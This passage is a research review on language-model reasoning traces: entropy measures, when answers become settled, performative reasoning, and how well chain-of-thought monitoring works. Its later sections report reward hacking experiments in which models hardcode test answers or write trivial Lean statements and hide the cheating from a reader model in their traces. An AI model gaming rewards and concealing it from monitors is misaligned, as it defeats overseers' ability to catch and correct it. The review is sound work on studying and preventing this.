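When selecting single tokens, by contrast, keeping those with the lowest entropy clearly beat random selection on AIME problems for four of the six models. For Qwen3-4B on AIME 2025, the score was 0.82, compared with 0.49 for random tokens. Most of this advantage disappeared on the science questions and logic puzzles.

The researchers suspected that digits were a confound. Where the context calls for a number, the model has only ten digits to choose from, so the entropy is usually low. Digits also make up much of the content of a mathematical trace. A method that keeps low-entropy tokens will therefore keep the numbers, whether or not their low entropy is related to their importance.

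To check this, they tried keeping only the digits, and keeping the low-entropy tokens without the digits. One trace was about finding the smallest positive perfect cube that is the sum of three consecutive integers. Given the 10% of tokens with the lowest entropy, a jumble of digits and symbols, gpt-oss-20b correctly answered 27. Without the digits, the text was mostly fragments such as "by by" and "a+", and the model answered 729. It also answered 729 when given only the digits, even though "27" appeared among them several times.

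The digits were therefore necessary in this example but not sufficient. The model may fail on a string of bare digits because it can't tell what the numbers refer to. To separate this problem from the choice of tokens, the researchers ran the model on the full trace and saved its activations at every layer. When the model later read the shortened trace, they replaced its activations at the kept tokens with the saved ones. Each kept token then had the same internal representation as in the full trace, including whatever the model had gathered from the text before it.

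The next table shows the average share of a trace's tokens that the six models needed to reach 90% of their full-trace accuracy on AIME 2025.

| Tokens kept | Text only | With original activations |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 73% | 32% |
| Low-entropy | 47% | 22% |
| Low-entropy, no digits | 100% | 70% |
| Digits only | 100% | 9% |
| High-entropy | 93% | 78% |

Keeping digits with their original activations worked best and required only 9% of the trace. Low-entropy tokens without digits did far worse than random tokens, which is good evidence that low entropy did not cause the advantage. Sentences with many digits also helped in some cases. For the smallest Gemma model, they beat random sentences by 0.05 to 0.16 on the three AIME sets, but for every model they did worse than random sentences on the logic puzzles.

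The paper concludes that information about the task is spread throughout the trace. A random third of the positions was enough once the activations were restored, which supports this. But the information is spread unevenly, since line breaks and the ends of sentences did much worse than random tokens, with or without their original activations.

The other 91% of the trace may still have been necessary. The model had processed the full trace when it produced the saved activations, so the activations at the digits could carry information from the deleted text. Restoring them shows where the model stores information, but not which sentences it could have left out.

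The re-test also gives little support to the idea that high-entropy tokens are noise. If they were noise, deleting them should often raise accuracy above the full-trace level. Keeping only low-entropy tokens did so in only 2.5% of the text-only tests, and never by a statistically significant amount.

### Entropy patterns in correct and incorrect traces

Even if entropy doesn't mark the important parts, its pattern over a whole trace might reveal good reasoning. Several studies have compared the patterns in traces that end in correct and incorrect answers. (Others measure the entropy of the answer, as opposed to the tokens of the trace.)

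Jiang and colleagues report that correct traces have more and larger drops in entropy from one token to the next than incorrect ones. For one AIME 2024 problem, the average entropy of a correct trace fell steadily after an early period of exploration, while that of an incorrect trace stayed high. They found the same difference after pooling traces from all the problems.

When traces from different problems are pooled, the correct ones come mostly from easy problems and the incorrect ones from hard problems. A difference in entropy between them may therefore only reflect that a model is less certain throughout a hard problem. Comparing correct and incorrect traces for the same question would rule out this explanation, but the published comparison does so only in the single example.

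They also turned the drops into a training reward. Leaving out a small allowance for noise, the score is

Σ_t max(H_(t−1) − H_t, 0) / log(T + 1)

where H_t is the entropy at position t and T is the length of the trace. The sum counts every drop and ignores every rise. Entropies of 2, 1 and 0 give a total drop of 2, but entropies of 2, 0, 2 and 0 give 4, so a trace can score highly by becoming uncertain again and again. Jiang and colleagues give the bonus only when the final answer is correct, and say that drops are not "standalone semantic validators".

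In *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning*, Gwak, Son and Kim (2025) asked whether good reasoning traces spread information evenly. According to the uniform information density hypothesis, people speak this way because a sudden burst of information is hard for a listener to process.

They averaged token entropy within each step and rescaled the averages to run from 0 to 1 within each trace. The variance of these values measures how uneven the trace is overall. They measured smoothness by counting sudden jumps, meaning changes between neighbouring steps more than three standard deviations from the trace's average change. They then sampled five traces per question and used each measure to pick one. This is a fairer comparison than pooling traces from different questions, since all five traces answer the same question.

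| Trace picked, AIME 2025 | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all traces | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| Lowest entropy | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| Fewest jumps | 0.53 | 0.69 |
| Most jumps | 0.27 | 0.63 |
| Most uneven overall | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| Most even overall | 0.33 | 0.66 |

Entropy in the most accurate traces changed smoothly from step to step but was uneven overall, typically high early on and low near the end. The effect was large for the DeepSeek model, but for Qwen3-8B, picking the trace with the fewest jumps raised accuracy by only 0.02, less than one problem out of 30. The pattern for overall unevenness also sometimes reversed. On another competition, a Llama model scored 0.27 with its most even traces and 0.18 with its most uneven ones.

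Length may explain part of the result. The measure counts jumps without dividing by the number of steps, so the trace with the fewest jumps will tend to be shorter.

In a further experiment, Gwak and colleagues asked the models to explain their reasoning to a listener. The traces became smoother from step to step and more uneven overall. Both changes had been associated with correct answers, yet accuracy fell from 0.67 to 0.63 for Qwen3-8B and from 0.41 to 0.37 for the DeepSeek model. They attribute this to the different aims of explaining and problem-solving. The result also means that a developer could produce the pattern associated with correct answers by changing the prompt, without improving the reasoning. They warn that their measures are "not guarantees of correctness".

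Belkhiter, Tirupathi and colleagues (2026), in *TRACES*, measured the entropy of step types instead of tokens. GPT-4o-mini labelled each step as one of 13 types, such as recalling a definition, exploring or verifying. Entropy is zero when a trace has only one type of step and high when it mixes many.

On MATH problems, incorrect traces were more varied. In the first half of the trace, an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model averaged 1.82 for incorrect traces and 1.61 for correct ones, but the standard deviations were above 0.3, so the two groups overlapped heavily. The number of loops differed more. Incorrect traces looped an average of 9.3 times from checking an answer back to setting up the problem and then to checking again, compared with 4.8 for correct ones. For QwQ-32B, the figures were 15.9 and 6.4, though only 33 of its traces were incorrect.

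Problem difficulty is a likely explanation here too. Of the 8-billion-parameter model's 105 incorrect traces, 62 came from problems at the hardest of five levels, compared with 232 of its 895 correct ones. A trace that goes back and forth on a hard problem may accurately reflect the model's reasoning.

### Right answers from faulty reasoning

All three studies use correct answers as a sign of good reasoning. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, show how the two can differ. They asked GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to solve 79 very difficult physics questions in numbered steps. Physicists and language models then looked for the first false step in each of the 237 solutions, and the lead author settled disagreements.

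Of the 154 solutions with a correct answer, 24 contained a genuine error. Only two of these errors undermined the argument for the answer. Of the rest, eight were either part of an approach the model abandoned or mistakes it later corrected, seven were in side remarks, and seven were slips in calculation or algebra that didn't affect the answer.

In one of these two, the question was whether a resonance frequency in a model of a violin goes up or down when a mute is attached to the bridge. The solution said "down" because an amplitude decreases. The frequency does go down, but because of the added mass. The other question asked how many values in a set were below 14. The solution wrongly claimed that two of the values were identical. They are about 11.79 and 11.85, so the count was still right.

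An entropy measure that perfectly predicted whether an answer was correct could look like a good detector of faulty reasoning, even if it carried no other information. On these solutions, it would flag the 83 with a wrong answer, all of which contained an error, and none of the 130 that were free of errors. It would miss all 24 faulty solutions with a correct answer, but its balanced accuracy (the average of the share of faulty solutions it flags and the share of sound ones it passes) would still be 0.888.

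Language models that check reasoning have a similar weakness. When Yeadon and colleagues told eight models the correct answer, the share of wrong-answer solutions that the models flagged rose by an average of 30 percentage points. The models showed no sign of improvement on the 24 solutions that contained an error but reached the correct answer, although so few cases give only a rough estimate.

Even a perfect test for errors would not test faithfulness. The violin solution may be faithful, if the model really did reach "down" by thinking about the amplitude. A model that makes an arithmetic mistake and carries it through to a wrong answer has also written a faithful trace. But a flawless derivation may rationalise an answer the model already had. Correct and incorrect traces can each be faithful or unfaithful, so a difference in entropy between them doesn't show which traces are faithful.

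### What token entropy measures

Token entropy measures uncertainty about both wording and the next step in the reasoning, such as whether to check a result or try another method. Neither kind of uncertainty shows whether the answer depends on the token the model writes.

In the triangle problem, a model might be equally likely to begin its last line with "so" or "thus". The entropy there is 1 bit, but the perimeter is 30 either way. After "25 + 144 =", the entropy is close to zero. If someone changes the 169 that follows to 196, a model that uses its steps will get a hypotenuse of 14 and a perimeter of 31, while a model that had already settled on 30 will still answer 30. The entropy before 169 could be the same for both models, so it would not distinguish them.

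## Tests of when the answer becomes settled during a trace

Instead of a model's uncertainty about its next token, researchers can measure its uncertainty about the answer, and how this changes as it writes.

Suppose a question has four options and the model starts with no preference among them, so the answer has 2 bits of entropy. If the model is made to answer after one paragraph, as in Lanham and colleagues' experiment, and gives 0.97 to one option and 0.01 to each of the others, the entropy is 0.97 × 0.044 + 3 × 0.01 × 6.64, or about 0.24 bits. The first paragraph removed 1.76 bits, and the rest of the trace can on average remove no more than the remaining 0.24. If the model had given these probabilities before writing anything, the same limit would apply to the whole trace. One would expect such early confidence if the trace were a rationalisation or the answer were memorised.

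### Information gain per step

Ton, Taufiq and Liu (2025) apply this idea to single steps in *Understanding Chain-of-Thought in LLMs through Information Theory*. They define the information gain of step j as

I(Y; X_j | X_{j−1}) = E[log p(Y | X_j)] − E[log p(Y | X_{j−1})]

Here Y is the correct answer, X_j is the trace up to the end of step j, and E is an average over many questions. For a single trace, the gain from a step is the change in the log-probability of the correct answer. A step that raises this probability from 1/4 to 1/2 has a gain of 1 bit, and the reverse change has a gain of −1 bit.

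The gain is estimated using a second model, the supervisor, trained to predict the correct answer from unfinished traces. A step's gain is how much the supervisor's prediction loss falls when that step is added to its input. This method requires the correct final answers but no labels for the steps.

The method is meant to find faulty steps. A correct step should make the correct answer easier to predict. Under Ton and colleagues' assumptions, once a model attempts an operation it never learned, neither that step nor any later one adds information about the correct answer.

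They compared information gain with a classifier that reads an unfinished trace and predicts whether its final answer will be correct. In a toy test with five operations on lists of integers, the third operation failed only when the second had produced certain values. The classifier learned to recognise those values and wrongly flagged the second operation as the error, while information gain fell at the third operation, where the error actually occurred.

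In a more realistic test, Llama-3-8B had to calculate 3x, 2y and then 3x + 2y. It got these right 80%, 98% and 42% of the time, with information gains of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.027 respectively, so the step it got wrong most often had the lowest gain.

GPT-4 wrote solutions to grade-school maths problems from the GSM8K dataset, getting every multiplication wrong. Ton and colleagues selected solutions so that subtraction, which was always correct, appeared only in those with wrong answers. The classifier gave both operations low scores, but information gain was 0.026 for multiplication and 1.06 for subtraction. On PRM800K, which contains solutions to competition problems with each step labelled by people, information gain averaged 0.168 for correct steps and 0.058 for wrong ones.

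The averages look better than the results for single steps:

| Test | Wrong steps caught by information gain | Correct steps it flagged | Wrong steps caught by classifier | Correct steps it flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy operations | 98% | 6% | 98% | 54% |
| GSM8K, altered | 95% | 62% | 100% | 100% |
| PRM800K | 84% | 37% | 55% | 18% |

The gains also depend on the supervisor. The values of x and y determine 3x + 2y, so an ideal reader knows the answer from the question and gains nothing from any step. The method estimates usable information for one particular supervisor. A supervisor better at arithmetic would find smaller gains in the same correct steps.

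Information gain can't detect when a trace rationalises a correct answer. In the triangle example, "25 + 144 = 169" makes 30 easier to predict whether or not the model had already settled on 30. A test of when a model settles needs to track the model's own answer, right or wrong, and use information from the model that wrote the trace.

### Three ways to read an unfinished trace

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of test in *Reasoning Theater* on two large models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. At many points in each trace, they used three methods to predict the model's final answer:

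- A probe, which is a small classifier trained on the model's activations, used the activations for all the text so far.
- Forced answering ended the reasoning and read off the model's probabilities for the four options.
- An outside reader, Gemini 2.5 Flash, saw only the text so far. It named the option the model seemed to be heading for, or gave "N/A" if the text showed no clear preference.

The probe was right 88% of the time, averaged over all positions in DeepSeek-R1's traces on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions. A probe trained on random labels was right 28% of the time, close to chance, which suggests that the real probe was reading information from the model rather than solving the questions itself.

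Boppana and colleagues call reasoning performative when the model is already confident of its answer but keeps writing as if it were still working it out. They measure this by comparing how fast a probe and an outside reader become more accurate over the trace. If the probe's accuracy rises from 0.85 to 0.95 and the outside reader's from 0.25 to 0.95, the slopes are 0.1 and 0.7, and the difference is 0.6. If both rise by the same amount, the difference is zero.

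| Model and questions | Probe against outside reader | Forced answering against outside reader |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

MMLU questions mostly require recalling facts, and the probe and forced answering often identified the final answer from the start, long before the text revealed it. On one question about the term "New World Order", the probe assigned a probability of more than 90% to one option as soon as DeepSeek-R1 had read the question. DeepSeek-R1 then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence stayed the same.

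On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three methods improved at nearly the same rate for DeepSeek-R1. For GPT-OSS, the difference was about half as large as on MMLU, so harder questions reduced the performative reasoning but did not eliminate it.

The measure is a difference in slopes, so it would be zero if the probe stayed 20 points ahead of the outside reader throughout a trace. The outside reader also had instructions to prefer "N/A" to an early guess, which lowered its accuracy near the start. But the instructions were the same for MMLU and GPQA, so they are unlikely to explain the contrast between the two.

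### Model size, backtracking and tokens saved

Boppana and colleagues repeated the MMLU test on four smaller models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. The probe's average accuracy was 55% on the smallest model (1.5 billion parameters), 73% on the 32-billion-parameter model, and 88% on the full DeepSeek-R1. Larger models know more of the answers without working them out, so the same question can produce genuine reasoning in a small model and performative reasoning in a large one. But the trend was not uniform, because the outside reader caught up with the probe faster on the full model than on the smaller ones.

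The study also looked at steps where the text changes course, such as a correction or a "wait, let me reconsider". If models wrote these for show, they should be just as common when the model is sure of its answer as when it is unsure. In 215 of 522 DeepSeek-R1 traces on MMLU, the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or above throughout. Changes of course made up 2.0% of the steps in these traces and 4.5% in the others. For GPT-OSS, the figures were 5.3% and 9.6%.

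Changes of course are therefore a sign of real uncertainty, but a weaker one than the paper's abstract suggests. According to the abstract, they occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in the probe's confidence, but the confident traces still had almost half as many per step.

The timing of these reconsiderations was even less informative. On MMLU, DeepSeek-R1 was about twice as likely to reconsider within ten steps of a sudden change in the probe's confidence as at other times. This didn't hold on GPQA, the pattern was different for GPT-OSS, and the results changed with the number of steps counted. A reader can't assume that a written reconsideration marks the point where the model's answer changed.

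Finally, Boppana and colleagues stopped traces once the probe's confidence reached a threshold, and took the probe's answer. On MMLU, a 95% threshold saved 68% of DeepSeek-R1's tokens and kept 97% of its original accuracy. On GPQA, an 80% threshold saved 50% of the tokens and also kept 97% of the accuracy. The abstract gives savings of up to 80% on MMLU and 30% on GPQA, with "similar accuracy". Most of the omitted text did not affect whether the answer was correct, but some of it did.

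### Settling step by step

In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (May 2026), Li, Yang and colleagues tested nine models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on seven reasoning benchmarks. They used the logit lens, a method that turns a layer's activations directly into probabilities for the next token. At each step, they checked whether the correct answer's probability was above 0.3 and whether the text had already mentioned that answer.

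Suppose the probability passes 0.3 at step 3 of a ten-step trace, and the text first gives the answer at step 9. The two signals disagree from step 3 to step 8, so they agree on 40% of steps. Average agreement across all models and benchmarks was 61.9%, ranging from 91.6% for a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on MMLU-Pro to 4.4% for Qwen2.5-32B on ProsQA, a planning task.

The researchers sorted 168,302 mismatches into five types. The most common type (58.0%) was the "confabulated step", where the model's internal signal hardly changes while the text continues. Replacing the text of these steps barely changed accuracy (a difference of −0.002). Cutting a trace at one of these steps gave an accuracy 7.8 percentage points higher than cutting it at a random step. This is good evidence that the models did not need most of this text to reach their answers.

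The 58% is weaker evidence that the models had settled early, because a mismatch can also occur when the text mentions the answer before the model favours it. The text counts as having reached the answer as soon as the correct answer appears, even if it appears only in a list of options. Li and colleagues also report that 85% of confabulated steps occurred without premature convergence, their term for the model settling at least two steps before the text states the answer.

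Agreement between the signals tended to be lower where writing a trace improved accuracy more (a correlation of −0.42 over 35 combinations of model and benchmark). ProsQA strongly influenced this result, and a rank correlation was not significant. Still, the result is a reason not to treat low agreement as a sign that a trace is useless.

In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) forced models to answer after every sentence of their reasoning. They kept only traces where the model was wrong without its reasoning and became much more confident with it. In these traces, confidence usually jumped at a single sentence. For gpt-oss-20b, the largest jump was typically 4.6 times the size of the next largest. This jump came after 43–68% of the tokens in gpt-oss-20b's traces, depending on the benchmark, and after only 13–23% in Gemma 4's.

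To test whether the text after the jump mattered, they changed some of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's traces on AIME 2025. When they changed 20% of the numbers after the jump, the model kept its answer in 95% of runs. When they instead changed 20% of the numbers up to the jump and removed the rest of the trace, it kept its answer in 61%. The later text did have some effect, since changing half of its numbers changed 28% of the answers. The comparison also makes the later text look less important than it may be, because the model could still read the intact reasoning before it.

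### When the leading answer changes

Tracking only the entropy of the answer can miss a change in which answer is most likely. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.7 to one answer and 0.3 to another, and a paragraph later the probabilities have swapped. The entropy is 0.88 bits both times.

*Answer-Distribution Trajectories*, by Gonzàlez I Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues (September 2026), proposed keeping the whole distribution of final answers. The researchers stopped each trace every 16 tokens, let the model continue from there 16 times, and counted the final answers. They proved that the entropy at each point doesn't determine which answers the model favours. In tests with sixteen models and four sets of questions, they also found that traces for the same question could have nearly identical entropy profiles but differ in which answer was most common. In one trace, the most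 common answer changed from 12 to 18.

The full distribution separates traces that reach the same result in different ways. In a correct trace, the model may favour the right answer throughout, come to favour it only late, or stop favouring it for a while. In a wrong trace, it may never favour the right answer, or may favour it only at first. Models with similar accuracy showed these patterns in quite different proportions. Some of the apparent changes could be due to chance, however, since a share of 0.7 estimated from 16 continuations has a standard error of about 0.11.

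Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues define a trace as committed from the point where one answer has at least 80% of the probability and stays at or above that level until the end. The model-task combinations with the highest accuracy committed earlier than average, so early commitment often indicates that the model is good at the task.

Low entropy also doesn't necessarily mean that the model could answer without more reasoning, because it keeps reasoning in each continuation. In the coin example, a model that reliably tracks the coin will reach the correct final state in all 16 continuations, even when they start before it has written anything, so the entropy of its answers is zero from the beginning. But if the model can't find the final state without writing the steps, forced answering at that point would give heads and tails equal probability, which is an entropy of 1 bit.

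*When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) describes the extreme case, a model that always picks its most probable token. If restarted from any point in its trace, the model will write the same text again and reach the same final answer, so the answer's stability doesn't show when it became settled.

### Does early settling make a trace unfaithful?

Only an answer settled before the first step fits the definition of a rationalisation, and even that doesn't prove the trace unfaithful, as Lanham and colleagues noted. Scalena and colleagues' models needed their reasoning to reach the answer, so the steps before the jump may be a faithful account even if everything after it is superfluous. *Drop the Act* (2026) similarly distinguishes a trace that ends once the answer is available from one whose steps support its conclusion. The steps of a valid proof followed by a long restatement support the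 conclusion, but the trace continues after the answer is available.

A model that has settled on an answer may still be checking it. In the four-option example, where the entropy is 0.24 bits, the model gives the other three options a combined 3% chance. Checking could be worthwhile if it caught the cases where one of them is right, even though it would nearly always leave the answer unchanged.

In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) examined what reasoning models write after first proposing an answer to a maths problem. They used 3,427 traces from each of eight models. The text after the first answer took up 16.8–47.8% of the tokens. More than 90% of the rechecks confirmed the previous answer, and for most models fewer than 2% corrected a wrong one. Accuracy still rose by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points between the first answer and the last.

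Some of the checking is therefore real, but much of it may be repetition. The models rechecked more on easy problems than on hard ones, where one would want more checking. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) found even less benefit for DeepSeek-R1, whose checks after an initial answer fixed only five failed answers, all by correcting the format.

Forced answering also makes the model answer at a point where it would normally have kept writing, which can substantially affect its accuracy. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) had three versions of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model add four- and six-digit numbers, and forced an answer after each small step. The models could often give the correct sum before any reasoning, but their accuracy then fell sharply, stayed low or unstable through much of the trace, and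 recovered near the end.

The models probably retained the sum, but a model interrupted after working out one column may give that column's result, or another partial result, as its answer. Halfway through, at most 18.8% of traces had reached a point after which every forced answer was correct, whichever versions wrote and read them. Testing only before the trace would have suggested that many answers were already settled, while testing in the middle would have suggested that few were. Dalton concludes that extracting an answer early doesn't show that the model has committed to it.

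Boppana and colleagues saw a milder version of this in two of their smaller models, where forced answering became less accurate in the second half of the trace while the probe did not.

Reasoning can also be useful when the early and final answers agree. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) reports that a forecasting model's forced answer matched its usual answer on 67% of questions. On about two-thirds of questions, the reasoning increased the probability of the leading answer. For a forecast, the difference between 60% and 90% confidence matters even if the predicted outcome stays the same.

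Probes avoid interrupting the model, but it is harder to know what they detect. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) tested this in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, using puzzles with several candidate answers. Just before a trace first named a wrong candidate, one probe predicted with 96.6% accuracy which candidate the model was about to name. A second probe, trained on the same activations to predict the final answer, was right only 22.1% of the time, compared with 18.6% for guessing. A probe that seems to find a decision may therefore be detecting the next word.

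This probably doesn't explain the MMLU results in *Reasoning Theater*. When Han and colleagues used a similar probe on Qwen3-8B's MMLU traces, it predicted the final answer much better than it predicted the next option mentioned. Before the trace had mentioned any option, the probe was already 40 percentage points more accurate than always choosing the most common letter. But they didn't find early settling in a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. A quarter of the way through its traces, a weaker probe predicted the final answer with 29.4% accuracy, against 26.7% for always choosing the most common letter.

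Changing the model's internal preference for an answer would test rationalisation more directly than reading that preference. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) proposes pushing a model's activations towards a wrong answer before it writes its trace. If the model then invents false premises to support that answer, or states true premises and draws a conclusion that doesn't follow, the answer has shaped the reasoning. This would show that the model can rationalise an answer it already favours, but not how often it does so without the push.

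## Training experiments that change how much a trace reveals

Researchers have also used mutual information as a training reward, to see whether it makes a model's traces more useful to readers. In other experiments, they have rewarded short traces, usually to save computation, and checked what the model leaves out.

Most of this work is about monitoring, in which a person or another model reads traces to catch bad behaviour in the output, such as a program that cheats on its tests. Being useful for monitoring is a weaker requirement than faithfulness, because a trace can reveal what a model is about to do without describing how the model decided to do it.

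### A limit on what a reader can gain

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, calculate how much a trace can help. Let X be the prompt, Z the trace, O the output and Y a property of the output, such as whether it cheats. An ideal reader first guesses Y from the prompt alone and then from the prompt and the trace. The gain in accuracy, δ, satisfies

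0 ≤ δ ≤ √(2 · I(Y;Z|X))

with the information in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits). The proof compares the reader's probabilities for Y with and without the trace. The gain can't exceed the total difference between the two sets of probabilities. Pinsker's inequality limits that difference to the square root of twice their divergence, and the average divergence over all traces is the mutual information.

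Suppose half of a model's programs cheat, so a reader who sees only the prompt can guess which ones cheat with 50% accuracy. If the traces carry 0.02 nats (0.029 bits) of information about cheating, the bound limits the gain in accuracy from reading them to 20 percentage points. The true limit is about 10 points, because the first step of the proof uses the total difference when half of it would be enough.

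A second result gives the minimum information a reader needs to reach a given accuracy. In the same example, the reader needs at least 0.119 bits for 70% accuracy, 0.531 for 90% and 0.919 for 99%. A reader can therefore do noticeably better than guessing with very little information, but reliable monitoring needs a trace that leaves almost no uncertainty.

### Necessary but not sufficient

If Y depends only on the prompt and the output, then

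I(O;Z|X) = I(Y;Z|X) + I(O;Z|Y,X)

The left side is how much the trace reveals about the output. The first term on the right is how much it reveals about cheating, and the second is how much it reveals about other features of the output. If the left side is zero, the reader learns nothing about either. A positive value doesn't guarantee that the reader learns anything about cheating, because the trace might reveal only which variable names a program will use.

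Anwar, Bakker and colleagues note that a rationalisation also meets the necessary condition because it predicts the output very well, so a high value is no evidence that a trace is faithful.

Probabilistic anchoring, the share of the answer's surprisal that a trace removes, is a similar quantity, but Peng and colleagues treat a high value as a warning sign. That is right for their setting, because their models had the answer in the prompt and a trace that reveals it may only be repeating what was there. When the prompt doesn't contain the answer, a high value is good for someone monitoring the model, who wants the trace to reveal the output even if the model settled on it early. If nobody knows whether the prompt contained the answer, a high value fits both cases.

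A real reader also makes mistakes that an ideal one would not, and the paper splits these into two kinds. Suppose a trace contains the line "handle the two listed cases directly". The reader may not realise that the program will contain only the answers to two tests, which is a failure to interpret the trace (the information gap). Or the reader may predict the program correctly but not count it as cheating, which is a failure to judge the property (elicitation error). The reader falls short of the ideal by at most the sum of the two errors. A hidden code increases the information gap for anyone without the key, and the steganographic gap is one way to measure that increase.

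In theory, reading the output is at least as good as reading the trace, because Y depends on the output. Readers with limited abilities may still find the trace easier to use. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* reports that monitors did far worse when they saw only a model's actions and outputs than when they read its reasoning.

### Mutual information as a reward

To turn this into a training reward, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues have the model write 16 responses to the same prompt, each with a trace and an output. For each output o with trace z, the training program then does the following:

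1. It computes the probability the model gives to o after z.
2. It computes the probability the model gives to o after each of the 16 traces, including z, and averages them.
3. It subtracts the logarithm of the average from the logarithm of the first probability.

If an output has probability 0.8 after its own trace and 0.2 on average, the result is log₂(0.8/0.2), or 2 bits. An output that is equally likely after every trace gets 0. The maximum is log₂ 16, or 4 bits, for an output that is impossible after the other 15 traces. On average, the result is no higher than the true mutual information. The program also adjusts the result for length, multiplies it by a constant and caps it, so that training doesn't increase mutual information at the expense of everything else.

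The method's main advantage is that nobody has to label which outputs cheat. But the reward depends on differences between attempts at the same prompt. In the coin example, 16 correct traces would all end in the same state, so each would get 0 bits despite describing the calculation perfectly. Traces from a model that openly cheated in the same way every time would also get 0 bits.

### Three tasks with flawed rewards

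The experiments used tasks in which a model can earn the reward without doing what the researchers want, a problem known as reward hacking.

- In the coding task, the model saw two of a problem's three tests and earned the reward by passing those two. It could cheat by writing their answers into the program.
- In the maths task, the checker also accepted wrong answers if they were negative, and the prompt hinted at this.
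- In the translation task, the model put mathematical statements into the proof language Lean and earned the reward if the result compiled. It could cheat by writing a trivial statement.

The models were 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5. Another copy of Qwen2.5 read the prompt and the trace and decided whether the model was cheating. The table compares four rewards: the flawed task reward alone, the task reward plus a bonus when the reader saw no cheating, those two plus the information reward, and an ideal version that replaces the information reward with a bonus for traces the reader judges correctly. The ideal version needs labels, which the information reward does not require.

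| Task | Reward | Reader's accuracy | Outputs that cheat | Outputs truly correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Task only | 92.5% | 95.7% | 3.3% |
| Coding | + reader's approval | 28.5% | 72.0% | 25.4% |
| Coding | + approval and information | 88.9% | 11.9% | 71.2% |
| Coding | + approval and labels | 94.4% | 5.5% | 79.3% |
| Maths | Task only | 31.9% | 99.1% | 0.6% |
| Maths | + reader's approval | 6.4% | 96.9% | 1.4% |
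| Maths | + approval and information | 94.3% | 1.3% | 19.0% |
| Maths | + approval and labels | 94.4% | 0.7% | 25.6% |
| Lean | Task only | 16.0% | 85.1% | 13.6% |
| Lean | + reader's approval | 0.8% | 98.4% | 0.6% |
| Lean | + approval and information | 51.2% | 25.8% | 23.3% |
| Lean | + approval and labels | 80.8% | 6.3% | 31.9% |

With the task reward alone, the coding model cheated almost every time, but its traces usually admitted it. In the other two tasks, the traces hid the cheating even though nobody had penalised admissions. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* describes two ways this can happen when researchers supervise only outputs. A model that learns to produce safe-looking outputs may start to write safe-looking traces too. Safe-looking traces may also make safe-looking outputs more likely, since the output depends on the text before it, so training reinforces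 those traces. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) also identifies flawed rewards as a cause.

Jia and colleagues saw the same thing when they trained a model on arithmetic problems with hints that were correct 75% of the time. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to follow the hints, including wrong ones, but seldom mentioned them. Four changes to the training method each made the model mention the hints substantially more often.

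Rewarding the reader's approval made concealment worse. One maths model worked out the correct answer to a problem, 285714, and then answered −285714. The reader saw only the sound reasoning and approved. Adding the information reward greatly reduced cheating in all three tasks. In a repeat of the Lean experiment with the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4, the cheating rate was 18.4% with the information reward added, compared with 83.2% under the task reward alone.

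### How to read the accuracy figures

The reader's accuracy improved much less than the table suggests, because a reader who never suspects cheating is usually right when few outputs cheat. After training with the information reward, such a reader would have scored 88.1% on coding, 98.7% on maths and 74.3% on Lean, while the actual reader scored 88.9%, 94.3% and 51.2%. The experiments are good evidence that the reward prevents cheating, but these accuracy figures don't show that it makes the remaining cheating easier to catch.

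A more direct experiment trained a 3-billion-parameter model on the coding task with the information reward but without the approval bonus. The reader generally missed fewer cheating programs but raised more false alarms. This suggests that combining the two rewards works because cheating is harder to hide when the trace has to predict the output, so the reader's approval starts to discourage it.

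The information estimate was a poor guide to the reader's accuracy. On the coding task, it was 0.002 nats when the reader's accuracy was 92.5% and 0.004 nats when accuracy was 28.5%. The model in the first case nearly always cheated, so even though its traces were honest, there was little variation in its behavior for them to reveal. On Lean, the estimate rose slightly when the approval bonus was added, while the reader's accuracy fell from 16.0% to 0.8%.

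Anwar, Bakker and colleagues also had GPT-5.4-mini score the traces from 0 to 4 for legibility and for coverage, meaning how completely they set out the reasoning. Legibility was at least 3.9 under all three rewards tested, so models that hid their cheating still wrote readable traces. Compared with the task reward alone, the information reward raised coverage from 0.8 to 2.6 on coding and from 1.0 to 2.5 on Lean. But on maths, coverage was 3.3 both with the information reward and with only the approval bonus, under which the model cheated 97% of the time. A high coverage score from a language model is therefore weak evidence that a trace reveals what matters.

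The information reward can also reduce performance somewhat. Fixing the flawed reward works better when researchers can do it. A model trained on the true reward correctly answered 23.6% of the maths problems, compared with 19.0% for one trained with the information reward. Setting the cap too high made a smaller coding model write very short traces and degenerate programs.

### Copied outputs and private codes

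A model could earn the information reward by copying its output into the trace. The paper tests for this by comparing models trained on that reward with models trained on the true reward. On coding, no trace contained the complete output. On maths, 76% of traces did, but so did 84% of the comparison model's, because a derivation normally ends with its answer. On Lean, the share rose from 0% to 53%.

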